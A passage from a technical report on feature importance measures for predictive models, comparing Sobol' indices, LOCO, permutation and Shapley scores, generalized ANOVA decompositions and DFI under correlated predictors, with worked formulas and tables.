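Requiring the total to be at least the main effect does not determine how much weight interactions should get. Both kinds of Shapley score in the table also meet this requirement under independence, as would $V_1 + 1000V_{12}$. The argument for a weight of 1 is that it makes the total index interpretable as the variance left when only $X_j$ is unknown. In a pure product of centered predictors, not knowing one factor leaves the entire output uncertain, so it makes sense to count the whole interaction for each factor. However, the total indices then add up to more than the output's variance, because an interaction of $k$ predictors is counted $k$ times.

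Permutation importance counts interactions in the same proportion as the total index, but it is twice as large, so an analyst has to halve it before comparing it with a main index. Otherwise an additive function would have a "total" of $2V_1$ and a main effect of $V_1$, and would seem to contain a strong interaction.

### The order reverses under correlation

Let $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$, where the predictors are standard normal with correlation $\rho$. There is no interaction, so the main and total effects should be equal. Instead, the definitions give

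$$M_1 = \text{Var}[(1 + \rho)X_1] = (1 + \rho)^2, \qquad T_1 = \text{Var}[X_1 \mid X_2] = 1 - \rho^2.$$

| Correlation | Main index | Total index | Variance of the output |
|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.9$ | 0.01 | 0.19 | 0.2 |
| $-0.5$ | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1 |
| $0$ | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| $0.5$ | 2.25 | 0.75 | 3 |
| $0.9$ | 3.61 | 0.19 | 3.8 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, the total effect seems to be about a nineteenth of the main effect, although the total should include the main effect. At $\rho = -0.9$, the total effect is larger, as it should be, but it is nineteen times the main effect, which would normally indicate a strong interaction.

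The two indices treat shared information in opposite ways. The main index asks what one learns from $X_1$ alone. At $\rho = 0.9$, a high value of $X_1$ implies a high value of $X_2$, and $X_1$ gets credit for both. The total index asks what remains unknown once one has $X_2$, which already reveals most of $X_1$. So each main index counts the shared part in full, while neither total index counts it at all. (The total index is the population version of LOCO under squared error, and whether a score ought to shrink in this way is a separate question.)

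With two predictors, the law of total variance shows exactly when the order reverses. Learning $X_2$ explains $M_2$ and leaves $T_1$, so $T_1 = \text{Var}[f(X)] - M_2$, and therefore

$$T_1 - M_1 = \text{Var}[f(X)] - M_1 - M_2.$$

If the predictors are independent, the right side is the variance of the interaction. When they are correlated, the right side is negative whenever the two main indices sum to more than the output's variance. At $\rho = 0.9$ the indices sum to 7.22, while the variance is 3.8.

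### Restoring the order by marginal sampling

One solution is to compute both indices as if $X_j$ were independent of the other predictors, $X_{-j}$, while leaving the joint distribution of those predictors unchanged. The earlier proof then applies, because $X_j$ and the block $X_{-j}$ are treated as two independent inputs. The main index becomes the variance of the partial dependence curve. The total index becomes the variance of $f$ when $X_j$ follows its marginal distribution and $X_{-j}$ is held fixed, averaged over the joint distribution of $X_{-j}$. For $x_1 + x_2$, both indices equal 1 at any correlation.

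Choi, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Meta-ANOVA*, use this version of the total index to screen out predictors before they approximate a complex model by a sum of simpler functions. They note that the index is zero exactly when the function does not depend on the predictor, so it is safe to discard a predictor whose index is zero. However, a nonzero index may reflect dependence only at combinations of values that never occur, because the method evaluates $f$ there too.

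The function $x_1(1 - 4x_2^2)$ on the four data points $(1,0)$, $(-1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(0,-1)$ shows how much marginal sampling can affect the gap between total and main effects. On the data, $f(x)$ always equals $x_1$, which has variance 0.5. Marginal sampling puts $x_2$ at $\pm1$ half of the time, where the slope in $x_1$ is $-3$, and at 0 the other half, where the slope is 1. The partial dependence curve is therefore $-x_1$, which has the wrong sign but the same variance of 0.5. The total index is $0.5 \times \tfrac12(1 + 9) = 2.5$, five times the main effect, and the whole gap comes from points such as $(1,1)$ that are not in the data.

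### Main effects of a correlated product

When $f$ is not additive, there is also no agreement on what the average effect is. Take $f(x) = x_1x_2$ again, now with standard normal predictors with correlation $\rho$. The variances below were calculated for this report from the definitions of the three effect curves, not taken from published results. They use the fact that $X_1^2$ has variance 2.

| Method | Curve for $X_1$ | Variance | At $\rho = 0.5$ | At $\rho = 0.9$ |
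|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial dependence | $0$ | $0$ | 0 | 0 |
| Accumulated local effects | $\tfrac12\rho(x_1^2 - 1)$ | $\rho^2/2$ | 0.125 | 0.405 |
| Conditional mean | $\rho x_1^2$ | $2\rho^2$ | 0.5 | 1.62 |

The slope of $f$ in $x_1$ is $x_2$. The first two curves differ because this slope averages zero over all cases, but $\rho x_1$ over the cases with a given value of $x_1$. The conditional-mean curve is steeper than both, with slope $2\rho x_1$. Half of this slope is the effect of $x_1$ itself, and the other half arises because cases with a higher $x_1$ tend to have a different $x_2$.

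Additive recovery rules out the conditional mean, but it cannot decide between partial dependence and accumulated local effects, which both satisfy it.

Replacing only the main index in the classical pair also fails, because the new main index can exceed the total index. For this product, the classical total index is $E[X_2^2](1 - \rho^2) = 1 - \rho^2$. At $\rho = 0.9$ it is 0.19, while the main index from accumulated local effects is 0.405. The main index is larger once $\rho$ exceeds about 0.82. A main index based on accumulated local effects therefore needs a total index of the same kind, which Zhu and Apley construct by accumulating the effects along separate paths through the data.

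### Generalized decompositions

Another approach is to adapt the functional ANOVA decomposition to dependent predictors. Giles Hooker proposed a way to do this in 2007, drawing on earlier work by Charles Stone. The decomposition is still a sum of pieces, but the pieces meet a weaker condition called hierarchical orthogonality. Each piece must be uncorrelated with every function of a smaller subset of its own predictors. For example, the interaction $f_{12}$ must be uncorrelated with every function of $x_1$ alone and every function of $x_2$ alone, so it can't contain anything a main effect could express. The main effects $f_1$ and $f_2$ may be correlated with each other.

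This is the right condition to relax because uncorrelated main effects are incompatible with additive recovery. All the averages use the real joint distribution, so the definition requires no extrapolation.

Chastaing, Gamboa and Prieur (2011), in *Generalized Hoeffding-Sobol Decomposition for Dependent Variables*, find the main effects $f_1$ and $f_2$ of two predictors $X_1$ and $X_2$ by alternating between two steps. The first step subtracts the current $f_2$ from the output and takes the conditional mean of the result given $X_1$, centered at zero, as the new $f_1$. The second step subtracts this $f_1$ from the output and updates $f_2$ in the same way, conditioning on $X_2$. The procedure converges unless one predictor is a function of the other.

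For the product with $\rho = 0.9$, every step gives a multiple of $x_j^2 - 1$. Starting from $f_2 = 0$, the first multiplier is 0.9, which is the centered conditional-mean curve. The next is $0.9 - 0.81 \times 0.9 = 0.171$ for $X_2$, then 0.761 for $X_1$. The multipliers settle at

$$\frac{\rho}{1 + \rho^2} \approx 0.497$$

for both predictors. Each main effect then has variance $2 \times 0.497^2 \approx 0.494$, a fourth answer for the same product. The remaining interaction has a variance of only 0.020, or 1.1% of the output's variance of 1.81. With two predictors, the generalized main effects form the best additive approximation of $f$, which is why they account for the other 98.9%.

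The decomposition also provides a pair of scores with the right order. Let the main effect be $\text{Var}[f_j(X_j)]$ and the total effect be the variance of the sum of all pieces that contain $x_j$. By hierarchical orthogonality, $f_j$ is uncorrelated with every interaction that $X_j$ takes part in, so

$$\text{total} = \text{Var}[f_j(X_j)] + \text{Var}\Big[\sum_{A \ni j,\ |A| \ge 2} f_A(X_A)\Big].$$

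The total effect is therefore at least as large as the main effect. If the decomposition is unique, the two are equal exactly when $f$ is additive in $X_j$. Uniqueness also gives additive recovery. If $f(x) = f_j(x_j) + f_{-j}(x_{-j})$, decomposing $f_{-j}$ among the other predictors gives a valid decomposition of $f$, which must be the only one.

At $\rho = 0.9$, the available pairs for $X_1$ are:

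| Pair of scores | $x_1 + x_2$: main | $x_1 + x_2$: total | $x_1x_2$: main | $x_1x_2$: total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classical indices | 3.61 | 0.19 | 1.62 | 0.19 |
| Marginal sampling | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Generalized decomposition | 1 | 1 | 0.494 | 0.514 |

Marginal sampling and the generalized decomposition give the same result for the sum but not for the product. Under marginal sampling the product is pure interaction, whereas under the generalized decomposition it contains almost no interaction. Both results are correct for the distributions they are based on. Someone predicting more cases from the same population can ignore the interaction, but an engineer who plans to set $x_1$ independently of $x_2$ needs to account for it.

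Instead of this pair, Chastaing and colleagues define one index for each piece as its variance plus its covariances with the other pieces, divided by the variance of the output. The indices sum to 1. For $x_1 + x_2$, each predictor has an index of 0.5. But for $x_1 - 0.5x_2$ at $\rho = 0.9$, the index of $X_2$ is $(0.25 - 0.45)/0.35 = -0.57$, and that of $X_1$ is 1.57. A negative share of the variance is hard to interpret as importance, so it seems better to report the variances and covariances separately.

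### What the generalized decompositions cost

A unique decomposition exists only under conditions on the data. Chastaing and colleagues require that, for any split of the predictors into two groups, the joint density be at least some fixed fraction of what it would be if the groups were independent. This rules out empty corners and even two correlated normal predictors, because the ratio of the densities falls toward zero where one predictor is very high and the other very low.

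Il Idrissi, Bousquet and colleagues (2023), in *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs*, prove that the decomposition exists and is unique under weaker conditions. One rules out predictors that are functions of other predictors, and the other limits how strongly functions of different groups of predictors can correlate. Two normal predictors meet both conditions whenever their correlation is strictly between $-1$ and 1. The decomposition is unique under hierarchical orthogonality, but Il Idrissi and colleagues point out that this requirement is a choice and that a different choice could lead to a different decomposition.

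When many combinations of values never occur, uniqueness can fail. *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models* (2026) attributes this to the geometry of the data rather than to any particular method. In the four-point data set, for example, $x_1^2 + x_2^2 = 1$ in every case, so $x_1^2$ is identical to $1 - x_2^2$ and can be called a main effect of either predictor.

Computation has been the main obstacle in practice. The explicit formulas for independent predictors do not apply to dependent ones, as *Hoeffding Concept Bottleneck Models with Applications to Overhead Images* (2026) notes. The number of pieces also grows quickly, and *L2 Boosting on generalized Hoeffding decomposition for dependent variables* (2013) warns that it can become prohibitive even if one stops at pairs. For example, 81 predictors form 3,240 pairs. Zhu and Apley describe existing methods as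 cumbersome and computationally demanding, and say that people rarely use them to score the predictors of models trained on observational data.

This objection has weakened. Bénard (2025), in *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm*, still calls estimating the decomposition from a data sample an open problem, but offers an algorithm for tree ensembles. Ferrere and colleagues give a method for any model. They take products of polynomials that each integrate to zero and divide each product by the density of the predictors in it. Averaging over the data multiplies by the same density, which cancels, so the zero integrals guarantee hierarchical orthogonality however the predictors depend on each other. The analyst then only needs to fit coefficients by least squares. The theory requires bounded predictors with a density that never gets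 close to zero.

Ferrere and colleagues tried this on six real data sets, using boosted trees and neural networks. Main effects and pairwise interactions together reproduced between 85% and 99% of the variance of the predictions. For census income and superconductor data, main effects alone reproduced 86% to 94%. This suggests that large interactions are less common among real cases than one might fear. The correlated product shows why these results don't imply that the models would be nearly additive at other combinations of values. There is also no theory yet of how large the method's estimation errors are.

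Another option is to build the model from the start as a sum of main effects and pairwise interactions. Hu, Chen and colleagues (2022) do this with boosted trees in *Using Model-Based Trees with Boosting to Fit Low-Order Functional ANOVA Models*. The fitted terms for pairs can still contain main effects, just as $x_1x_2$ contains $10x_1$ when $X_2$ has mean 10, so they remove these in a step called purification. For each pair, they fit the best sum of two one-predictor functions to the pair's term, subtract it from the term and add it to the main effects. The importance of each main effect and each interaction is then the standard deviation of its purified function.

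### One score or two?

The case for a single score is mostly practical. A biologist who can follow up ten genes out of a thousand needs one ranked list, and two lists may have different genes at the top. The Shapley share is a natural compromise because it lies between the main index and the total index when the predictors are independent.

But a compromise loses information that the two separate scores provide. A Shapley share of 1 could belong to a predictor with $V_1 = 1$ and no interactions, or to one with no main effect and an interaction of variance 2. The first predictor's effect curve describes what it does in every case, while the second's is flat and wrongly suggests that the predictor does nothing.

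Someone deciding which predictors to drop needs the total effect, because a predictor with no main effect can still be essential through interactions. The main effect is useful for understanding how the average prediction changes with a predictor. If only one score is reported, it should be the one that fits the decision. The total effect is the safer default because missing an interaction usually does more harm than keeping an unnecessary predictor.

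A more serious objection to reporting two scores is that readers will interpret the gap between them as interaction even when it is not. The classical pair for $x_1 + x_2$ at $\rho = -0.9$ would mislead them badly. This is a good reason not to report the classical pair for correlated predictors, but the objection does not apply to a pair that satisfies the requirement. Even then, the size of the gap depends on whether the scores describe all combinations of predictor values or only realistic ones, so an analyst should say which.

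The gap also does not identify the other predictors in the interaction. In the bike data, a large gap for the hour of the day would not show that the hour interacts with whether it is a working day. Scores for individual pairs can identify the predictors involved, but there may be thousands of pairs. Herbinger and colleagues instead split the data repeatedly into regions, choosing each split to make the effects within a region as uniform as possible. In their bike example, splitting on whether it is a working day replaces one misleading curve for the hour with two that fit the cases they describe much better.

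## Should a score depend on correlation between predictors?

In the function $x_1 + x_2$, the total index of $X_1$ falls from 1 to 0.19 when the correlation between the two predictors rises from 0 to 0.9, even though the function and the distribution of $X_1$ stay the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman call such a change correlation distortion. A measure with additive recovery would not change, because its score for a predictor depends only on that predictor's own term. Other researchers doubt that the change is a distortion, since a predictor that mostly repeats another is easier to do without.

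### A linear model with one independent predictor

Zhu and Apley compare the common measures on the linear model

$$f(x) = \beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2 + \beta_3x_3,$$

where all three predictors are standard normal, $X_1$ and $X_2$ have correlation $\rho$, and $X_3$ is independent of both. Let the outcome be $f(X)$ plus independent noise.

For LOCO, the best prediction without $X_1$ puts $\rho X_2$, the average of $X_1$ given $X_2$, in its place. This adds an error of $\beta_1(X_1 - \rho X_2)$ to the prediction, so

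$$\text{LOCO}_1 = \beta_1^2\,\text{Var}(X_1 - \rho X_2) = \beta_1^2(1 - 2\rho^2 + \rho^2) = \beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2).$$

Conditional permutation importance is again twice LOCO, or $2\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)$. The scores of $X_2$ have the same form with $\beta_2$.

The conditional Shapley value of $X_1$ in a single case is $(\beta_1 + \tfrac12\rho\beta_2)x_1 - \tfrac12\rho\beta_1x_2$. Its mean square is

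$$\Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\beta_2}{2}\Big)^2 + \Big(\frac{\rho\beta_1}{2}\Big)^2 - \rho^2\beta_1\Big(\beta_1 + \frac{\rho\beta_2}{2}\Big),$$

which depends on the other predictor's coefficient as well as on the correlation.

The remaining scores have additive recovery, so they ignore $\rho$ and $\beta_2$. Permutation importance is $2\beta_1^2$, and the others are $\beta_1^2$.

In the table, $\beta_1 = 1$ and $\beta_3 = 0.5$, so $X_1$ has twice the coefficient of $X_3$.

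| Score | $X_1$ at $\rho = 0$ | $X_1$ at $\rho = 0.5$ | $X_1$ at $\rho = 0.9$ | $X_3$ at any $\rho$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance of the ALE or partial dependence curve | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Mean squared Shapley value, marginal | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 |
| Permutation importance | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0.5 |
| LOCO | 1 | 0.75 | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Conditional permutation importance | 2 | 1.5 | 0.38 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared Shapley value, conditional, $\beta_2 = 1$ | 1 | 1.31 | 1.13 | 0.25 |
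| Mean squared Shapley value, conditional, $\beta_2 = -1$ | 1 | 0.44 | 0.06 | 0.25 |

At $\rho = 0.9$, LOCO and conditional permutation both rank $X_1$ below $X_3$. In general this happens when $\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2) < \beta_3^2$, or

$$|\rho| > \sqrt{1 - \beta_3^2/\beta_1^2}.$$

The correlation needed to reverse the ranking is 0.87 when $\beta_3$ is half of $\beta_1$, and 0.44 when $\beta_3$ is 90% of $\beta_1$.

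The conditional Shapley score is harder to predict. When $\beta_2 = -1$, $X_1$ scores lower than $X_3$ once the correlation exceeds about 0.68. When $\beta_2 = 1$, a positive correlation raises the score of $X_1$ above its value under independence.

### The case for ignoring correlation

Under Verdinelli and Wasserman's correlation-free axiom, the score of $X_j$ may depend on the distribution of $Y$ given the predictors, the distribution of $X_j$, and the joint distribution of the other predictors, but not on how $X_j$ is related to those other predictors.

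The axiom that a score should not depend on correlation between predictors is stronger than additive recovery, because it applies to every function, not just those additive in $X_j$. Some measures with additive recovery fail it. For $f(x) = x_1x_2$ with standard normal predictors that have correlation $\rho$, permutation importance is $2 + 2\rho^2$ and the variance of the ALE curve is $\rho^2/2$. The total index under marginal sampling is 1 at every correlation, as the axiom requires.

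Verdinelli and Wasserman's main motivation is the regression coefficient, whose meaning doesn't depend on how the predictors are correlated. LOCO multiplies $\beta_1^2$, which they call the intrinsic importance, by a factor that measures how poorly the other predictors can reconstruct $X_1$. A reader who sees a small LOCO value can't tell which factor is small. They grant that the value is technically correct, but they expect people to misread it as evidence that the outcome hardly depends on $X_1$.

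The choice matters in practice when the correlation will not last, as when the engineer starts to set two process temperatures independently. If the temperatures had a correlation of 0.9 and each has a coefficient of 1, each has a LOCO score of 0.19 on the old data and would have a score of 1 on the new data, with the same $f$. This is one reason Zhu and Apley consider the underestimation of correlated predictors as serious a problem as extrapolation.

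Correlation should still affect how sure an analyst is about a score. In a linear regression, the standard error of the estimate of $\beta_1$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{1 - \rho^2}$, so it is 2.3 times as large at $\rho = 0.9$ as at $\rho = 0$, and 7.1 times as large at $\rho = 0.99$. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider the limiting case, where $X_1$ is an exact copy of another predictor. Any confidence interval for a correlation-free score would then be infinitely long, whereas LOCO is zero. They think it makes more sense to conclude that the importance of $X_1$ is impossible to estimate from such data than that $X_1$ is unimportant, though they call this a matter of opinion.

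These arguments are most convincing when the true relationship is known to be linear, because the coefficients still apply after the engineer breaks the correlation. If we only have a flexible model that fits the data well, it has to extrapolate to the new settings, and a score that ignores correlation is no more reliable than those extrapolated predictions.

### The case for counting redundancy

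Reyero Lobo and colleagues argue that whether correlation distorts a score depends on what the score is for. In their example of predicting house prices, floor area and the number of rooms contain much the same information, while the neighborhood adds something neither captures. Someone who wants to measure unique contributions has good reason to discount area and rooms, but someone who only wants to know which predictors are useful may not, because both predict the price well.

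Suppose the predictors in the linear model are floor area ($X_1$), the number of rooms ($X_2$) and a neighborhood rating ($X_3$), with coefficients 1, 1 and 0.5 and a correlation of 0.9 between area and rooms. If a property website stops collecting floor area, the mean squared error of the best model rises by 0.19. If it stops collecting the neighborhood rating, the error rises by 0.25. A website that has to drop one of the two should therefore drop floor area, even though its squared coefficient is 1 and the rating's is only 0.25.

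LOCO scores are also easy to interpret. A score of 0.19 means that the expected squared error rises by 0.19 without the predictor. Verdinelli and Wasserman ask, "What does a Shapley value of 7.2 mean?" and have no good answer. A squared coefficient also has a clear meaning, but only in a linear model.

Hooker and Mentch prefer scores that refit the model or sample conditionally. Their main reason is that ordinary permutation makes a flexible model extrapolate. In a simulation with ten predictors, two of them correlated, they compared four alternatives:

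- dropping the predictor and refitting;
- shuffling its column and refitting;
- drawing its values conditionally and refitting;
- drawing its values conditionally without refitting.

All four measures ranked the predictors in nearly the same order, and all four gave the two correlated predictors lower scores as the correlation rose. Hooker and Mentch call this the compensation effect, since the remaining predictor makes up for the missing one. They accept it as a property of these scores, and Zhu and Apley note that in the 2021 version of the paper, Hooker, Mentch and a third author, Zhou, also prefer scores that behave this way.

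Hooker and Mentch also compared scores on hourly bike rentals, using a random forest with 14 predictors. Temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation but low when they shuffled it and refitted the forest. One likely explanation is that the data also include the "feels like" temperature, which the refitted forest can use instead with little loss of accuracy. They warn that someone who screened predictors by ordinary permutation might have kept temperature and discarded the year, which could have harmed the later analysis.

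LOCO's weakness here is that it removes only one predictor at a time. In the house-price example, area and rooms each score 0.19, but dropping both raises the error by $\text{Var}(X_1 + X_2) = 3.8$, ten times the sum of their scores. Discarding every predictor with a score below 0.2 would lose nearly all the model's accuracy. Hooker and Mentch point out that none of the one-predictor scores they discuss can reveal this joint importance, and they recommend also removing or permuting pairs of predictors together and refitting.

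Verdinelli and Wasserman describe a systematic way to do this. They start with the predictor of interest, add whichever other predictor is most correlated with it, and keep adding predictors in the same way, computing LOCO for the whole group each time. The score can't fall as the group grows. For floor area, the score is 0.19 alone, 3.8 with the number of rooms added, and 4.05 with all three predictors. The jump at the second step shows that area scored low because it was redundant.

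Statisticians have long reported both kinds of number side by side. A regression table usually gives each coefficient and its t-statistic, the estimate divided by its standard error. With $n$ cases and noise variance $\sigma^2$, the squared t-statistic of $\beta_1$ is roughly

$$\frac{n\,\beta_1^2(1 - \rho^2)}{\sigma^2} = \frac{n}{\sigma^2}\,\text{LOCO}_1.$$

The coefficient does not depend on the correlation, while the t-statistic shrinks as the correlation grows. Few people would call either number a distortion of the other. But when an analyst reports a single score called "importance", readers don't know whether it behaves more like the coefficient or the t-statistic.

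### Different procedures for the same total index

An analyst who dislikes the factor $1 - \rho^2$ in LOCO might hope to avoid it with a method that doesn't refit the model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues show why this fails. Under squared error, several procedures that look quite different all estimate the total Sobol' index of the population regression $\mu$, $E\big[\text{Var}[\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}]\big]$. (Their theorem prints $\text{Var}[Y \mid X_{-j}]$ in this expression, which would also include the variance of the noise.)

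| Procedure | Equivalent expression |
|---|---|
| Compare the predictions of two regressions | $E\big[(\mu(X) - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big]$ |
| Refit without $X_j$ | $E\big[(Y - \mu_{-j}(X_{-j}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big]$ |
| Average $\mu$ over $X_j$ given the others | $E\big[(Y - E[\mu(X) \mid X_{-j}])^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big]$ |
| Replace $X_j$ by a conditional draw $\tilde X_j$ | $\tfrac12\Big(E\big[(Y - \mu(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}))^2\big] - E\big[(Y - \mu(X))^2\big]\Big)$ |
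| Compare the shares of variance explained | $\text{Var}(Y)\,(R^2 - R^2_{-j})$ |

Refitting and averaging agree because averaging $\mu(X)$ over $X_j$ given the other predictors produces exactly $\mu_{-j}(X_{-j})$, the regression without $X_j$.

The correction factor for a single conditional draw is $\tfrac12$, and it approaches 1 as the analyst averages predictions over more independent draws. Let $V$ be the variance of $\mu(X)$ given $X_{-j}$. With $m$ draws, the average prediction has variance $V/m$, so its expected squared difference from the true prediction is $V(1 + 1/m)$, and multiplying by $m/(m+1)$ gives $V$. With 100 draws the correction is only 1%. For $X_1$ in the linear model at $\rho = 0.9$, the uncorrected score is 0.38 with one draw and 0.192 with 100, and both become 0.19 after the correction.

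Some textbooks put LOCO and conditional permutation in separate categories. Much like Fisher and colleagues, Christoph Molnar, whom Reyero Lobo and colleagues quote, holds that LOCO describes the learning algorithm, while conditional permutation describes one particular model. Reyero Lobo and colleagues reply that people usually use both to learn about the population, where the two scores are equal.

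Molnar's distinction still matters for explaining a given $f$, because the equalities hold only for squared error and a model equal to $\mu$. If $f$ has learned something false, conditional draws show how much $f$ relies on it, while refitting produces another model that may not have learned it.

The procedures also differ in how well they estimate the common target. On a bike-rental data set, Reyero Lobo and colleagues trained boosted trees at least 50 times with different random seeds. The methods that aim at the total index produced similar scores and rankings, but results from those that refit the model varied more from run to run. Conditional draws also have the advantage that the estimated score of a predictor that adds nothing to the others converges to zero if either the model of the outcome or the model of the predictor is correct.

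### Normalized LOCO

The simplest way to remove the effect of correlation in the linear model is to divide by it. Hooker and Mentch suggest this as a possible correction, and Verdinelli and Wasserman define the normalized score

$$\text{nLOCO}_j = \frac{\text{LOCO}_j}{E\big[(X_j - E[X_j \mid X_{-j}])^2\big]}.$$

In a linear model this equals $\beta_j^2$. It uses only real combinations of predictors, so it requires no extrapolation, and Verdinelli and Wasserman recommend it over ordinary LOCO and Shapley values.

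It is exact only for linear models. Take $f(x) = x_1^2$, where $X_1$ has correlation $\rho$ with another standard normal predictor, $X_2$. Given $X_2$, the variance of $X_1^2$ is $4\rho^2X_2^2(1 - \rho^2) + 2(1 - \rho^2)^2$. Averaging over $X_2$ gives

$$\text{LOCO}_1 = 2(1 - \rho^2)(1 + \rho^2), \qquad \text{nLOCO}_1 = 2(1 + \rho^2).$$

The variance of $X_1^2$ is 2. By this standard, at $\rho = 0.9$, LOCO is far too low (0.69) and normalized LOCO is far too high (3.62). As $\rho$ approaches 1, the normalized score approaches 4, the average squared slope of $x_1^2$. So normalized LOCO does not have additive recovery, even though it agrees with the coefficients of a linear model.

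With interactions, dividing can make matters worse. For $f(x) = x_1^2x_2^2$, correlation can raise the LOCO score instead of lowering it:

| Correlation | LOCO | Normalized LOCO |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 6 |
| 0.5 | 14.6 | 19.5 |
| 0.9 | 9.5 | 49.7 |

High correlation also makes the normalized score harder to estimate. At a correlation of 0.99 the denominator is about 0.02, so dividing by it multiplies any error in the LOCO estimate by about 50. Verdinelli and Wasserman also found a bias in random forest estimates. They simulated a linear outcome with a coefficient of 5 on the predictor of interest and $-2$ on each of 20 others, all equally correlated. The normalized score should have been 25 at every correlation, but the estimate from a standard forest fell further below 25 as the correlation rose. Fitting a linear regression first, and then a forest to its residuals, largely removed the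 bias. This remedy works well when the true relationship is close to linear, but that is also when a forest is least needed.

### Decorrelated LOCO

Decorrelated LOCO is the value that LOCO would have if $X_j$ were independent of the other predictors and everything else stayed the same. Verdinelli and Wasserman define it as

$$\text{dLOCO}_j = \frac{E\big[(\mu(\tilde X_j, X_{-j}) - \mu_0(X_{-j}))^2\big]}{\text{Var}(X_j)}, \qquad \mu_0(x_{-j}) = E\big[\mu(X_j, x_{-j})\big],$$

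where $\tilde X_j$ is a marginal draw, independent of $X_{-j}$. The numerator is the total index under marginal sampling. The score satisfies all three of their axioms: it is zero only for predictors that $\mu$ does not use, it ignores correlation, and it equals $\beta_j^2$ in a linear model. For $x_1^2$ it is 2 and for $x_1^2x_2^2$ it is 6, at every correlation.

Verdinelli and Wasserman nevertheless call correcting for correlation "a Faustian bargain", because it introduces two new sources of error.

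The estimate of decorrelated LOCO uses marginal sampling, so it has to extrapolate into regions with little data. In one simulation, the outcome depended linearly on a predictor $W$, and another predictor equaled $3W^2$ plus noise. The real cases lay along a parabola, but the sampled combinations filled the space around it, and the estimate was much too small.

The bias of a LOCO estimate is roughly proportional to the square of the error in the fitted regression. Decorrelated LOCO has first-order bias, which is proportional to the error itself. With 10,000 cases and a regression error of about $n^{-1/3}$, or 0.046, the squared error is 0.002. This is well below the ordinary sampling error of about $1/\sqrt n = 0.01$, so the bias can be ignored when computing a confidence interval for LOCO. The unsquared error is more than four times the sampling error, so an interval for decorrelated LOCO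 that ignores the bias could easily miss the true value.

In principle, an analyst can correct this bias by weighting each case by the density its predictor values would have under independence, divided by their actual density. For two standard normal predictors with correlation 0.9, the weight is about 0.27 at $(1, 1)$ but about 3,500 at $(1, -1)$. A single unusual case could dominate the result, and the analyst would also have to estimate the densities. Verdinelli and Wasserman conclude that the correction is impractical, especially under strong correlation, where decorrelated LOCO would be most useful.

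They also sketch a compromise that changes the weights in the Shapley value to favor subsets of predictors that predict well and are nearly independent of $X_j$. Adding $X_j$ to such a subset reveals its effect with little interference from correlation. In two simulated examples, the result was closer to decorrelated LOCO than ordinary LOCO was, but they present the compromise only as a proof of concept.

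### Disentangled Feature Importance

Du and colleagues, including Wasserman, propose another approach, Disentangled Feature Importance (DFI). It transforms the correlated predictors into independent latent variables, scores those, and then passes the scores back to the original predictors.

For two standard normal predictors with correlation $\rho$, the simplest version writes

$$X_1 = aZ_1 + bZ_2, \qquad X_2 = bZ_1 + aZ_2,$$

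where $Z_1$ and $Z_2$ are independent standard normal variables, $a^2 + b^2 = 1$ and $2ab = \rho$. At $\rho = 0.9$, $a^2$ is about 0.72 and $b^2$ about 0.28. The analyst computes the total index of each latent variable. The score of $X_1$ is then $a^2$ times the index of $Z_1$ plus $b^2$ times the index of $Z_2$, and the score of $X_2$ reverses the weights. In general, the weights are the squared rates at which each original predictor changes with each latent variable.

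For $\beta_1x_1 + \beta_2x_2$, this gives $X_1$ a score of

$$\beta_1^2\Big(1 - \frac{\rho^2}{2}\Big) + \rho\beta_1\beta_2 + \frac{\beta_2^2\rho^2}{2}.$$

The table compares DFI with the other repairs at $\rho = 0.9$.

| Score | $X_1$ in $x_1 + x_2$ | $X_1$ in $x_1 - x_2$ | $X_1$ in $x_1^2$ | $X_2$ in $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LOCO | 0.19 | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Normalized LOCO | 1 | 1 | 3.62 | 0 |
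| Decorrelated LOCO | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| DFI | 1.9 | 0.1 | 1.595 | 0.405 |

DFI scores depend on correlation. The score of $X_1$ is $1 + \rho$ in $x_1 + x_2$ and $1 - \rho$ in $x_1 - x_2$, although its coefficient is 1 in both. Du and colleagues describe the method as free of correlation distortion, which is different from satisfying the correlation-free axiom. The latent variables are independent, so a predictor does not lose credit merely because another predictor carries the same signal. In $x_1 - x_2$, however, the two signals mostly cancel when $\rho$ is close to 1, so both predictors receive little credit.

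Critics object mainly to the last column. The function $x_1$ does not depend on $X_2$, yet DFI attributes two fifths of the variance to $X_2$ because it is a proxy for $X_1$. Reyero Lobo and colleagues object that DFI reliably gives zero scores to irrelevant latent variables but not to irrelevant original predictors, so it can lead to many false discoveries. A geneticist who followed up every gene with a high score might spend much of the budget on genes that are merely correlated with the relevant ones.

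Du and colleagues intend this result. They guarantee a zero score only for a predictor that is irrelevant and independent of all the others. In their view, LOCO is the right tool for selecting predictors, while DFI is for finding which measurements carry the predictive signal, even if several carry the same one. They warn against reading a high DFI score as evidence that a model needs the predictor. This is a reasonable purpose, but it concerns how to credit shared information rather than how strongly $f$ responds to each input.

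DFI scores also depend on the choice of transformation, which is why Du and colleagues describe DFI as a family of measures. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are exact copies with variance 1 and $f(x) = x_1 + x_2$. In one of their examples, the transformation produces one latent variable that equals both predictors and another that is pure noise, which gives each predictor a score of 4. The symmetric transformation above, with $a = b = 1/\sqrt2$, gives each a score of 2. The data and the function are the same in both cases, so an analyst who reports a DFI score also has to report the transformation.

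## The conflict with scores that sum to the variance

At a correlation of 0.9, DFI gives each predictor in $x_1 + x_2$ a score of 1.9, and the two scores add up to 3.8, the variance of the output. Decorrelated LOCO gives each a score of 1, for a total of 2. Many analysts would prefer the first pair, because they want the scores to divide up the variance of the output:

$$\sum_{j=1}^d \text{score}_j = \text{Var}[f(X)].$$

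Zhu and Apley agree that this sum-to-variance property looks desirable, but they leave it off their list because it conflicts with additive recovery.

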